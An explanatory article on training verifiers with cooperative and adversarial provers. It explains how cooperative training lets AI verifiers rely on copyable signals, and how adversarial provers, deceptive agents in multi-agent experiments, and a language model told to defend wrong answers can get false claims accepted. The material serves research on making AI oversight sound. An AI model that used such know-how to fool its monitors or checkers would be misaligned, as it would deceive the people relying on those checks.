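# Training verifiers with cooperative and adversarial provers

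## Provers, verifiers and what it means to be fooled

A verifier is a person or computer program that must decide whether a claim is true. A more capable party, the prover, sends messages meant to convince the verifier, which then accepts or rejects the claim. Computer scientists have studied such pairs since the 1980s as part of the theory of proofs. Machine-learning researchers took them up later because AI models produce code, derivations and advice that the people and programs checking them could not have produced themselves. One way to get a better checker is to train it alongside the model it checks. The result depends heavily on what the prover is rewarded for. If the prover always helps, the verifier can come to rely on messages that a dishonest prover could send just as easily.

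Suppose a prover claims that 91 is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers, and sends the number 7 as support. The verifier can divide 91 by 7, get exactly 13, and accept, or it can skip the division. If a helpful prover had sent a real factor with every composite number and a 0 with every prime during training, the rule "accept anything that looks like a factor" would get every training example right with less work than dividing. Now a different prover claims that 97, which is prime, is composite and also sends 7. A verifier that divides gets a remainder of 6 and rejects the claim. A verifier using the shortcut accepts it because 7 still looks like a factor.

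This is a toy example, since a computer can test whether a number is prime without help. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a case closer to practice, in which a powerful model writes code to meet a specification. The code is hard for anyone to follow, and a weaker but trusted model that could not have written it has to decide whether it meets the specification.

### Interactive proofs

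Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, set out the division of labour between prover and verifier that later work adopted. Their prover has unlimited computing power. Their verifier is limited to polynomial time, which means its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The verifier relies only on the randomness of its own coin flips, without any assumption about what the prover is or whether it is honest.

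The factor example is the simplest kind of proof system, in which the prover writes down one string and the verifier checks it. Goldwasser and colleagues compared such proofs to those that can be "written down in a book", and wanted to add those that can be "explained in class", where the listener interrupts with questions. An example in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), shows what the questions are for. Call *y* a residue modulo *x* if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. The prover claims that *y* is not a residue. To test this, the verifier secretly picks a random number *z* that shares no factor with *x*, then flips a coin to decide whether to send the prover *z*² or *z*² times *y*, reduced modulo *x*. The prover has to work out which one it received.

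If the claim is true, the second kind of number is never a residue, so a prover strong enough to recognise residues answers correctly every time. If the claim is false, both kinds are residues with exactly the same distribution, and the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all *n* rounds is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds, however much computing power it has. The verifier relies on asking questions that a liar has no information to answer, rather than on learning to spot liars.

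This work gives two conditions, completeness and soundness. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which carried the set-up over to neural networks, defines them for yes-or-no questions. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when the right answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can trick it into "yes" when the right answer is "no". Soundness therefore has to hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has built yet, while completeness needs only one good prover.

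Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. The rule that accepts factor-shaped messages is also complete, because a prover could send 7 with every composite number and the verifier would accept each one. Division satisfies both conditions, provided the verifier rejects 1 and the number itself as factors. Otherwise, it would accept 97 as composite when sent the message 1. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) states the same two conditions for language models that solve mathematics problems. Its version of soundness requires the verifier to give a score of zero to every possible solution text with a wrong answer, whether or not any model has written it.

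Proof systems that involve chance must allow for some error. Hammond and Adam-Day write ε_c for the permitted probability of rejecting a true claim and ε_s for the permitted probability of accepting a false one, and they require the two to add up to less than 1. This excludes verifiers that ignore the claim. For example, a verifier that accepts at random 30% of the time rejects true claims with probability 0.7 and accepts false ones with probability 0.3, which add up to exactly 1.

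Human verifiers can also carry out a sound check incorrectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, add this kind of mistake to the theory and find that each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one of their examples, a reviewer checks a conference schedule whose author claims it has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements, and the reviewer makes 60 checks, each time picking a requirement at random. The bad schedule passes with probability 0.95⁶⁰, about 5%. But if the reviewer makes a mistake on one check in a hundred, and each mistake leads to rejection, a schedule that meets every requirement passes only 55% of the time.

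Whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections matter more depends on what the system does next. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that check a language model's reasoning step by step. They argue that accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the system builds on the steps it accepts, whereas after a wrong rejection it can ask the model to try again. They also prove that, for some families of verifiers, allowing one wrong acceptance instead of none removes an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

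### Counting the errors

Completeness and soundness are all-or-nothing properties, but experiments measure rates, whose names are easy to mix up. The table below illustrates them with a small example in which a prover claims that each of ten numbers is composite. One verifier has learned to accept any message that is a single digit greater than 1, while the other divides the number by the message to check the claim.

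| Number | Message | Is the claim true? | Single-digit rule | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 49 | 7 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 77 | 7 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 91 | 7 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| 143 | 11 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| 61 | 3 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 83 | 5 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 97 | 7 | no | accepts | rejects |
| 89 | 1 | no | rejects | rejects |
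| 101 | 10 | no | rejects | rejects |

Four measures follow from these verdicts.

| Measure | Meaning | Single-digit rule | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of true claims that the verifier accepts | 4 of 5 = 0.80 | 5 of 5 = 1 |
| Precision | share of accepted claims that are true | 4 of 7 = 0.57 | 5 of 5 = 1 |
| Specificity | share of false claims that the verifier rejects | 2 of 5 = 0.40 | 5 of 5 = 1 |
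| False-acceptance rate | share of false claims that the verifier accepts | 3 of 5 = 0.60 | 0 of 5 = 0 |

The last two always add up to 1. Engineers of fingerprint and face recognition systems use much the same measure, the *false accept rate (FAR)*, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms.

Of these measures, precision is the most likely to mislead. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, points out that neither recall nor precision takes any account of the negative cases that a classifier gets right, and that precision shifts with the mix of cases in the test. If the single-digit rule is tested on 95 true claims and 5 false ones, with the same error rates as before, it accepts 76 true claims and 3 false ones. Its precision rises from 57% to 96%, although it is just as likely to accept a false claim. The false-acceptance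 rate is the right measure for a question about deception because it depends only on how the verifier treats false claims.

The distinction between precision and specificity matters for reading the 2021 paper. Anil and colleagues state their goal as the possibility of perfect recall with a guarantee of perfect precision. That wording is fine, since a verifier that accepts anything has perfect precision exactly when it accepts no false claims, which is also when its specificity is perfect. When they are not perfect, the two measures can differ. The results tables have a column headed "precision" that pairs values of 0.0 with a recall of 1.0, which is impossible because a verifier that accepts every true claim has some correct acceptances and therefore a precision above zero. The column must report specificity, the term used in the captions.

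Even the false-acceptance rate depends on the messages used to measure it. The 0.60 comes from the single-digit rule and the five messages that happened to accompany the primes. A prover that knew the rule would send 7 every time and push the rate to 1. Soundness concerns that worst case, while a test set of recorded messages measures an average. Hammond and Adam-Day separate the two aims for code checking. Training for low average loss yields a verifier that is probably right about a new piece of code, even if some code can still fool it, while training for low worst-case loss aims at a verifier that is unlikely to be fooled by any code. Most machine learning minimizes average loss, which seems the wrong aim for a verifier facing a prover that chooses its messages deliberately.

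### What each side learns to do

Anil and colleagues turn the two roles into two loss functions, quantities that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right] \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y' \mid x, z)\right]$$

*x* is the input (the number), *z* is the prover's message, and *p_v* is the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer after seeing both. *y* is the true answer, *y′* is the answer that the prover defends, and 𝔼 is the average over training examples. The negative logarithm of an answer's probability is zero when the verifier is certain of that answer and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Both losses depend only on the probabilities the verifier assigns, so the prover is rewarded for moving the verifier towards *y′*, regardless of whether its message is truthful.

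If the designer sets *y′* = *y*, the result is **cooperative training**. The two losses become identical, and prover and verifier are in effect one system with a message channel in the middle. If the verifier puts 90% on "composite" for the number 97, both have a loss of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10). That loss falls if the prover finds some signal for "prime" and the verifier learns to read it, whether or not the signal is evidence that 97 is prime. In the 2021 experiments, verifiers trained this way were easy to deceive.

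Anil and colleagues propose fixing *y′* at "yes" instead, so that the prover always argues that the number is composite. When that claim is true, as it is for 91, the prover and the verifier still have the same loss, and the prover does best by sending whatever helps the verifier see the truth. When the claim is false, as it is for 97, the same prover does best by misleading the verifier. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 90%, its own loss is 2.30, but the prover's is only 0.11.

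An adversarial prover need not always lie. A prover that always lied, with *y′* set to the wrong answer every time, would oppose the verifier on 91 as well and would never have a reason to send it a factor. The verifier could learn to distrust such a prover but would never learn what a good proof looks like. **Adversarial training** is any training in which the verifier also faces provers that are rewarded for getting false claims accepted. One way to do this is to use a single prover that always argues for "yes". Kim and Lee instead have one model play two roles with equal probability, a faithful one and a "sneaky" one that has to argue for a wrong answer.

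### Where the two sides settle

When the losses differ, training no longer minimises a single quantity, and researchers describe its possible end points with two ideas from game theory. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gives the usual pairing, with Nash equilibrium for players who choose at the same time and Stackelberg equilibrium for players who choose in order.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. One example is a verifier that checks the prover's message by division, paired with a prover that sends a true factor whenever there is one. The verifier makes no mistakes, and the prover has no other message that would get the prime 97 accepted.

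In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will pick its best reply. Suppose the verifier leads and the prover argues for "yes". If the verifier can check a proposed factor by division, it would not choose to accept every plausible-looking factor unchecked, because the prover's best reply would be to send 7 as a supposed factor of every prime.

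Both ideas describe equilibria, which training may never reach. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning process meeting a minimal set of requirements can converge to Nash equilibria in every game. Anil and colleagues concede that exact equilibria are hard to compute, and warn that a verifier used before its training reaches one could behave unexpectedly.

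## How a helpful prover leaves a verifier open to deception

In cooperative training, the prover and the verifier minimize the same loss, which avoids the conflict that makes it hard for adversarial games to converge. But this loss falls whenever the prover's messages help the verifier tell the two answers apart, and a lying prover could use most ways of doing this equally well.

### A signal that a liar can copy

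Anil and colleagues studied the problem on a task small enough to analyse completely. The prover sees a single bit *x*, which is 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one of 16 tokens, numbered 0 to 15. The verifier sees only the token and has to say whether *x* is 1. Tokens 0 and 1 reveal the input, because the prover can never send token 1 when *x* is 0, or token 0 when *x* is 1. It can send tokens 2 to 15 whatever the input. The task is named after the binary erasure channel, a model in information theory in which a bit arrives either intact or as a blank, but never flipped.

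Token 1 proves that *x* is 1, just as a true factor proved that 91 is composite. A verifier that answers "1" to token 1 and "0" to every other token is complete, because the prover can always send token 1 when *x* is 1. It is also sound, because no prover can send token 1 when *x* is 0. Accepting any other token would break soundness, since an adversarial prover could send that token when *x* is 0.

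Suppose a cooperating prover and verifier settle on token 5 for "1" and token 8 for "0". The verifier is right every time and the loss is at its minimum, so switching to token 1 for "1" would gain nothing. The prover has 15 permitted tokens for each answer, which makes 225 combinations, and 14 of those fail because both answers share a token. The other 211 all give perfect accuracy, and only 15 of them use token 1 for "1".

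The same limitation appears in a wider family of cooperative games called Lewis games, after the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker describes an object to a listener, and both receive the same reward if the listener identifies the object. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the loss in these games into two terms. The first measures how ambiguous the speaker's messages are, and is zero when every message refers to a single object. The second measures how far the listener is from the best possible listener for that speaker. Neither term depends on whether a different speaker could send the same message about a different object, but token 1 is better than token 5 only in this respect.

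### How token 5 comes to mean "1"

A code like this can grow out of an accident. If 0 and 1 are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that *x* is 1 after the verifier receives token 5:

$$P(x{=}1 \mid \text{token }5) = \frac{P(\text{token }5 \mid x{=}1)}{P(\text{token }5 \mid x{=}1) + P(\text{token }5 \mid x{=}0)}$$

Suppose that early in training the prover happens to send token 5 in 90% of cases where *x* is 1 and in 10% of cases where *x* is 0. The formula gives 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90, so the verifier minimises its loss by assigning 90% probability to "1" whenever it receives token 5.

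A cooperative prover then adapts to the verifier. When *x* is 1, sending token 5 gives the prover a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.69 for a token that leads the verifier to assign each answer a probability of 0.5, so the prover sends token 5 more often. When *x* is 0, token 5 gives a loss of 2.30, so the prover sends it less often. Both changes make token 5 a better guide to the answer, the verifier becomes more confident in it, and the token becomes a code for *x* = 1.

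Now a dishonest prover takes over. When *x* is 1, it still sends token 5 in 90% of cases, but it also sends token 5 whenever *x* is 0. The probability that *x* is 1 given token 5 drops to 0.90 / (0.90 + 1.00) = 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 before any message. A verifier that was still learning would adjust after making mistakes, but one that has stopped learning keeps assigning 90% to "1" and accepts every false claim.

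Token 1 cannot lose its meaning in this way. The verifier never receives it when *x* is 0, whatever the prover does, so the formula gives 1 as long as the prover sometimes sends it when *x* is 1. The verifier rarely received token 5 when *x* was 0 only because one prover rarely sent it then. Cooperative training doesn't let the verifier distinguish one prover's behavior from a constraint on all provers, because both produce the same data.

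A prover that always argues for "1" disrupts the code as it forms. When *x* is 0, this prover's loss is now 0.11 if it sends token 5 and 0.69 if it sends a coin-flip token, so it sends token 5 more often and the token loses its value as evidence. The same happens to any other free token that the verifier starts to rely on. Only token 1 keeps its value, which gives the prover a reason to use it when *x* is 1. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this outcome under certain conditions. In their simulation, the verifier soon learned that token 0 meant "0", and by around iteration 400 it had learned the sound rule.

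### Messages that never came up in training

Even a prover and verifier that happened to choose the honest tokens would have a problem. Suppose the prover always sends token 1 for "1" and token 0 for "0". The loss is an average over the messages the prover sends, so the verifier's answers to tokens 2 to 15 don't affect it. Those answers depend on the verifier's random starting weights and what it learned from tokens 0 and 1. A deceptive prover needs only one token that the verifier wrongly accepts. If the verifier's answers to the 14 unused tokens were coin flips, it would reject all of them only once in 16,384 cases.

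Cooperative training excludes very few of the rules a verifier could follow. A verifier that gives a fixed answer to each of 16 tokens follows one of 65,536 possible rules. All but four of them let a helpful prover reach perfect accuracy, but only one is both complete and sound. Training does not pick rules at random, so these counts are not probabilities. Still, a perfect score with a helpful prover is very weak evidence that the verifier follows the complete and sound rule.

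A small experiment in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) suggests that idle message channels can make agents easier to exploit in practice. In Simple Push, a competitive game for two agents, adversaries trained to exploit their opponents at first failed to beat them. The researchers then let each agent see a token chosen by the other, which had no effect on the game or the rewards. The adversaries now succeeded when there were 50 or more possible tokens, but still failed with fewer than 25. The agents were rivals from the start, so the result bears on unfamiliar messages and not on cooperation. Training also became less stable as the number of tokens grew, which might account for part of the effect.

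### Testing a verifier that has stopped learning

Training accuracy does not reveal either weakness, because a verifier that relies on token 5 and one that relies on token 1 both score 100% with the provers they trained with. Testing on new inputs, the usual check for memorisation, does not help either, because the same prover's messages will contain the same patterns. Anil and colleagues compare such a pattern, which correlates with the right answer without supporting it, to a poker player's "tell".

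High accuracy can be misleading in adversarial training too. On the erasure task, the verifier received five updates for every update to the prover. A verifier that learns this much faster could keep spotting the prover's latest sign of deception without learning what counts as proof. Measured success can even rise while real performance falls. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model that graded its own answers earned more reward while its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

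Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the verifier, meaning that they stop its learning, and give the other side more resources. They do this in two ways:

- They go on training the prover against the frozen verifier. On the erasure task, 500 further steps brought it close to the point where it stopped improving.
- They optimise the message directly. Starting from the prover's own message, a numerical optimiser called L-BFGS adjusts it, usually for fewer than 300 steps, to raise the verifier's score for "yes" as far as possible.

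A retrained prover must produce all its messages with one network, whereas direct optimisation can tailor a message to each input and may find messages that no prover network would have sent. In both versions, the prover can drop the pattern that used to give it away, and the verifier can no longer learn to recognise the new one. This resembles the game in which the verifier commits first and the prover gives its best reply.

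The erasure task used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units in the prover and one in the verifier, and the experiments ran on a laptop. Anil and colleagues compared a verifier trained with a prover that always argued for "1" to one trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer.

In the second task, FindThePlus, the verifier needs the prover's advice about where to look but can judge for itself what is there. Each input is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, three squares wide, which is either red or blue. The prover claims that the plus is blue. (The paper's text gives the positive label to red and its figures give it to blue, but the choice makes no difference.) The prover sees the whole grid and sends the verifier a list of 32 numbers. The verifier uses them to decide where to point four movable windows, then classifies what it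 sees through them.

Before the game began, Anil and colleagues trained the prover to recognise the colour of the plus with about 80% accuracy. Its first messages then carried some information, which made the verifier less likely to ignore them. Training the prover fully in advance made the results worse.

The adversarially trained pair learned a protocol that a person can follow. If there is a blue plus, the prover sends its position and the verifier accepts. If there is none, the prover points to the patch that looks most convincing, and the verifier rejects the claim. The paper does not describe the codes that the cooperative pairs used, but the design allows them. For example, the verifier's windows can move past the edge of the grid, where they show only zeros. A helpful prover could therefore signal "blue" by pointing off the grid, but a dishonest prover could send the same signal for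 any image.

The table below gives the scores of the frozen verifiers. Specificity is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects.

| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Adversarial training: recall | Adversarial training: specificity | Cooperative training: recall | Cooperative training: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
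| Erasure channel | optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | retrained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The paper mislabels its specificity columns as "precision". The label hardly matters for the 0.99, because either reading implies that about 1% of false claims got through.

The cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every claim from a determined prover, whether it was true or false. If true and false claims are equally common, such a verifier is right half the time.

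### How much the two experiments show

The specificity of zero is more informative on FindThePlus than on the erasure task. The erasure task has only one false claim, that *x* is 1 when it is 0. If any one of the 15 tokens available to a liar persuades the verifier, the liar wins every time and specificity is zero. FindThePlus has many images without a blue plus, and the cooperatively trained verifier failed on all of those in the test.

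The perfect scores need more caution. On the erasure task, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier reached precision and recall of 1, so the finding is that adversarial training could reach those scores at all. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the reported figures come from the saved version that did best against optimised messages, in the best of four runs with different random starts. They show what adversarial training can achieve on this task, but a typical run may well have done worse. It is unclear from the paper whether the cooperative runs were selected the same way. If they were, even the best cooperative run was completely open to deception.

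Finding one false proof that a verifier accepts shows that the verifier is unsound, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is sound. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers might accept false proofs that are hard to find. On the erasure task, trying all 16 tokens would settle this, but no such exhaustive check is practical for lists of 32 numbers.

The strength of the search therefore matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues ran a milder test with language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, over up to 12 rounds. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When they also told the prover that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18 (9.1%).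 The prover was following instructions and had not been trained against this verifier, and Zhang and colleagues say that the rates do not cover every prover that might adapt to it. The rates also do not show whether cooperative training does harm, because the two models had not trained together.

The most obvious limitation of the 2021 work is its scale. Hammond and Adam-Day note that it covers only small models and small problems, and that its protocol restricts what a verifier can check. The prover sends a single message, and the verifier has to decide without asking questions. They trained verifiers to tell whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) have the same structure. Verifiers that could question the prover over several rounds learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while the one-message protocol brought no improvement.

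That weakness bears more on what adversarial training can achieve than on the case against cooperative training. Extra rounds would not remove the incentive behind the token 5 code, because a prover and verifier that share a loss can hide a signal in a long exchange at least as easily as in one message. The argument about the loss also does not depend on model size. The toy experiments do not show how often larger models, trained on richer tasks, would settle on such a code when real evidence is also available.

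### Related failures in teams of agents

Robotics research had produced a close parallel a year earlier. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated agents to share information while exploring a grid or finding their way to assigned goals. They then froze the team and replaced one member with an agent that maximized only its own reward. They tested the new agent both with and without the ability to send messages to the others. Finally, they resumed training the team with the new agent still present and sending messages. The table gives the average reward of the cooperative agents.

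| Task | Original team | Frozen team, silent newcomer | Frozen team, newcomer sends messages | Team after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a grid | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Exploring half of a divided grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching assigned goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Comparing the silent newcomer with the talking one shows how much damage the messages alone did. On the third task, a silent newcomer hardly affected the team, while a talking one reduced the team's reward by about two thirds. On the first task, the newcomer earned 103.7 when it could send messages and 45.5 when it could not. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to decode the messages and found that the original agents reported their positions and progress truthfully, while the newcomer sent false reports.

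The newcomer learned to deceive without being instructed to, because it was competing with the others for limited rewards. In a version without that competition, its messages made no difference. The team recovered most of its losses once it could learn again, much as a verifier that was still learning would stop trusting token 5. These agents chose movements rather than judging claims, so they are only loosely comparable to a verifier, but their weakness also came from trusting messages that had always been honest.

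Language-model agents can also learn to stop checking during use, with no change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each completed a task and then reviewed the other's work, for ten rounds. The agents were supposed to accept work only after reading its complete log, but the logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could exchange only about a thousand, so the rule required them to reject everything. After each round, the agents learned whether their verdicts were correct. Since the other agent's work was correct about 87% of the time, an agent that followed the rule usually learned that it had been wrong.

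An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches the truth. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, accepting its work without evidence earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 87%, accepting earns 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3, so blind trust is the better choice. Agents based on Qwen3.6-27B ended up accepting each other's work without the log in 65% of rounds. Neither agent was trying to deceive the other, so the experiment shows how checking stops but doesn't measure how much a liar could then gain.

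A penalty for accepting bad work is an obvious remedy, but the right size depends on how reliable the other agent is. In a version where correct verdicts earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, Luo and colleagues calculate that the extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work must exceed

$$\lambda^* = \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

before rejecting becomes the better choice. That is about 11 points when the other agent is right 87% of the time, and 196 when it is right 99% of the time. The more reliable the work, the larger the penalty needed to keep anyone checking it.

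Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depended on whether the full log had arrived. If it hadn't, an agent lost a point for accepting the work, even if the work was correct, and received no penalty for rejecting it. If the log had arrived, the agent gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. After this training, the agents accepted each other's work without the log in 1% of rounds, with no detectable drop in how well they did their own tasks.

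## Private codes between cooperating models

Cooperating models can develop a private code, a convention that signals the answer through features carrying no real evidence for it. The best-studied case is selective rationalization, in which one model picks a few words from a text and a second model classifies the text from those words alone. The two models train cooperatively, with the first as prover and the second as verifier. Researchers trying to make text classifiers explainable encountered this failure on real product reviews two years before Anil and colleagues published their experiments.

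### Selecting a rationale

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the method for uses such as medicine, where people need to check the basis of a prediction. A *generator* reads the whole text and marks each word as selected or not. A *predictor* sees only the selected words, called the rationale, and predicts the label. Words outside the rationale cannot affect the predictor directly, but they can affect it indirectly by influencing which words the generator selects.

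Nobody shows the generator a correct rationale. The two models learn by minimising a shared cost:

$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here *ŷ* is the predicted rating, *y* is the true one, and *z_t* is 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 otherwise. The first term measures the error. The second penalises each selected word, and the third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases. The two λs set the size of these penalties.

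Lei and colleagues tested the method on about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. When the task was to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words the best generator selected came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate.

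The generator clearly found the right sentences, but these scores do not show that the predictor used the selected words as evidence. Any word from the right sentence counts as correct, whatever the two models use it for.

### The comma and the full stop

Suppose the generator selects one full stop from every positive review and one comma from every negative review. Nearly all reviews contain both marks, so neither mark reveals anything about the beer. The predictor can still classify every review correctly if the generator has worked out the answer from the full text. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure *degeneration* in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In another of their examples, the generator selects the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, so the predictor can tell the class from the word's position.

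The cost function favours such codes. A single comma in the middle of a review adds λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the cost. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", which a person would accept as a reason for a high appearance rating, adds 6λ₁ + 2λ₂. If both lead to the same prediction, choosing the comma gives a lower cost.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. The optimal solution then selects at most one feature from each input. In their example with images of handwritten digits, a selector and a classifier trained together with an existing method called L2X identified the digit with 96% accuracy from one pixel per image. The selector can convey a great deal about the digit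 through its choice of pixel, even though the pixel itself contains little information about it.

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier on random subsets of the features. This classifier never trains with the selector, so it learns no code from it, and a selection scores well only if the selected features themselves predict the label.

A generator that starts without the label has to learn to classify the text before it can signal the class. Yu and colleagues removed this obstacle in an attempt to improve accuracy. Their "introspective" generator first runs an ordinary classifier on the full text and then receives the predicted label as an extra input. It now has only to turn a label into a signal, much like the prover that saw the bit in the token task. Yu and colleagues expected this to make degeneration worse, and tested it on three tasks:

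- predicting from a full beer review whether the appearance rating was high or low, using 10% of the words;
- making the same prediction from the sentences about appearance alone;
- choosing one of 19 labels for the relation between two marked items in a sentence, such as cause and effect.

For the second and third tasks, they also trained a separate classifier on the words the generator left out. In the table, precision is the share of selected words that match the human annotations, and all figures are percentages.

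| Selection | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision | Appearance sentences: accuracy from selected words | Appearance sentences: accuracy from the rest | Relations: accuracy from selected words | Relations: accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 87.6 | – | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Generator without the label | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
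| Generator with the predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |

The extra input brought accuracy on the beer tasks almost up to the level of a classifier that reads everything, but the selections got worse. The appearance sentences give the clearest evidence of a code. A classifier reading only the words that the label-aware generator left unselected still reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% after a random selection. The generator had therefore removed less evidence than a random selection would, yet its partner reached 87.0% from the selected words. On the relation task, the leftover words were less informative than after a random selection (56.6% against 64.9%), so the generator must have selected some real evidence there.

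Generators without the label can degenerate too. In an experiment on sentences about a beer's appearance, Yu and colleagues penalised rationales that took up more than 20% of the words or came in more than three pieces. The generator mostly selected colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", and accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. They suggest that the generator was using one group of colours for positive reviews and another for negative ones. This evidence is weaker, because a beer's colour may well affect how people rate its appearance, and Yu and colleagues inferred the code from the selected words without testing for it separately.

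They also argue that codes are less likely when the predictor predicts an exact rating, as in the 2016 experiments, than when it chooses between two classes, because exact ratings give the generator more detailed feedback. That may be why the problem was not obvious at first.

A code made of ordinary words is hard for a reader to notice. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a selector that bases its decision on one passage but gives the predictor another that will lead it to the same answer. For a mixed product review, the selector might base its verdict on a detailed comparison of good and bad points, then pass on only the word "nice", which supports the verdict but isn't the reason for it.

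More capable generators should find codes more easily, though the evidence for this is thin. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, built a generator from the language model BERT and scored its selections from film reviews against human annotations using F1, which combines precision and recall. The generator scored 30.0 when BERT's weights stayed fixed and 27.6 when training could adjust them, but the second figure varied by about 3 points between runs, so the drop could be chance. Replacing some unimportant words in each selection with random ones during training, which disrupts any code that relies on them, raised the adjustable generator's score to 33.3.

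### How selection creates a correlation

A full stop does not predict the label in the original reviews, so the correlation has to come from somewhere else. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace it to the generator's choices. Take equal numbers of positive and negative reviews that all contain a full stop. If the generator selects it from 90% of the positive ones and 10% of the negative ones, it becomes a sign of a positive review in the same way that token 5 became a sign of "1":

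$$P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}\text{full stop}) = 0.5 \qquad\qquad P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}\text{full stop},\, g) = 0.9$$

The label *Y* and the pattern *Z* are independent in the data, but they may not be independent given the generator *g*. The generator takes the whole review as input, so whether it selects a full stop can depend on the label even though the full stop itself does not. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work overlooked this by treating the generator's selections as if they reflected the original data.

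Joint training can reinforce a poor selection that the predictor has already learned to rely on. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests this by first training a predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, then training it with a generator to judge the palate. The opening sentence usually describes the beer's appearance, and it contained the passage that people had marked as relevant in only 0.2% of test reviews. With 10 rounds of this early training, the generator later selected the opening sentence in 63.9% of test reviews, and with 20 rounds it did so in all of them. This was not a private code, because always choosing the same sentence cannot signal a label, but it shows why codes persist. The predictor does badly on sentences it has never seen, so the generator keeps avoiding them, and the predictor never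 learns to use them.

In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a comma or a full stop before the first sentence of each review, and the mark matched the label 75% of the time. The passages about palate predicted the label more accurately, but the generator selected the opening sentence in every test review. This correlation was already in the data, whereas Liu and colleagues are concerned with correlations that the generator creates.

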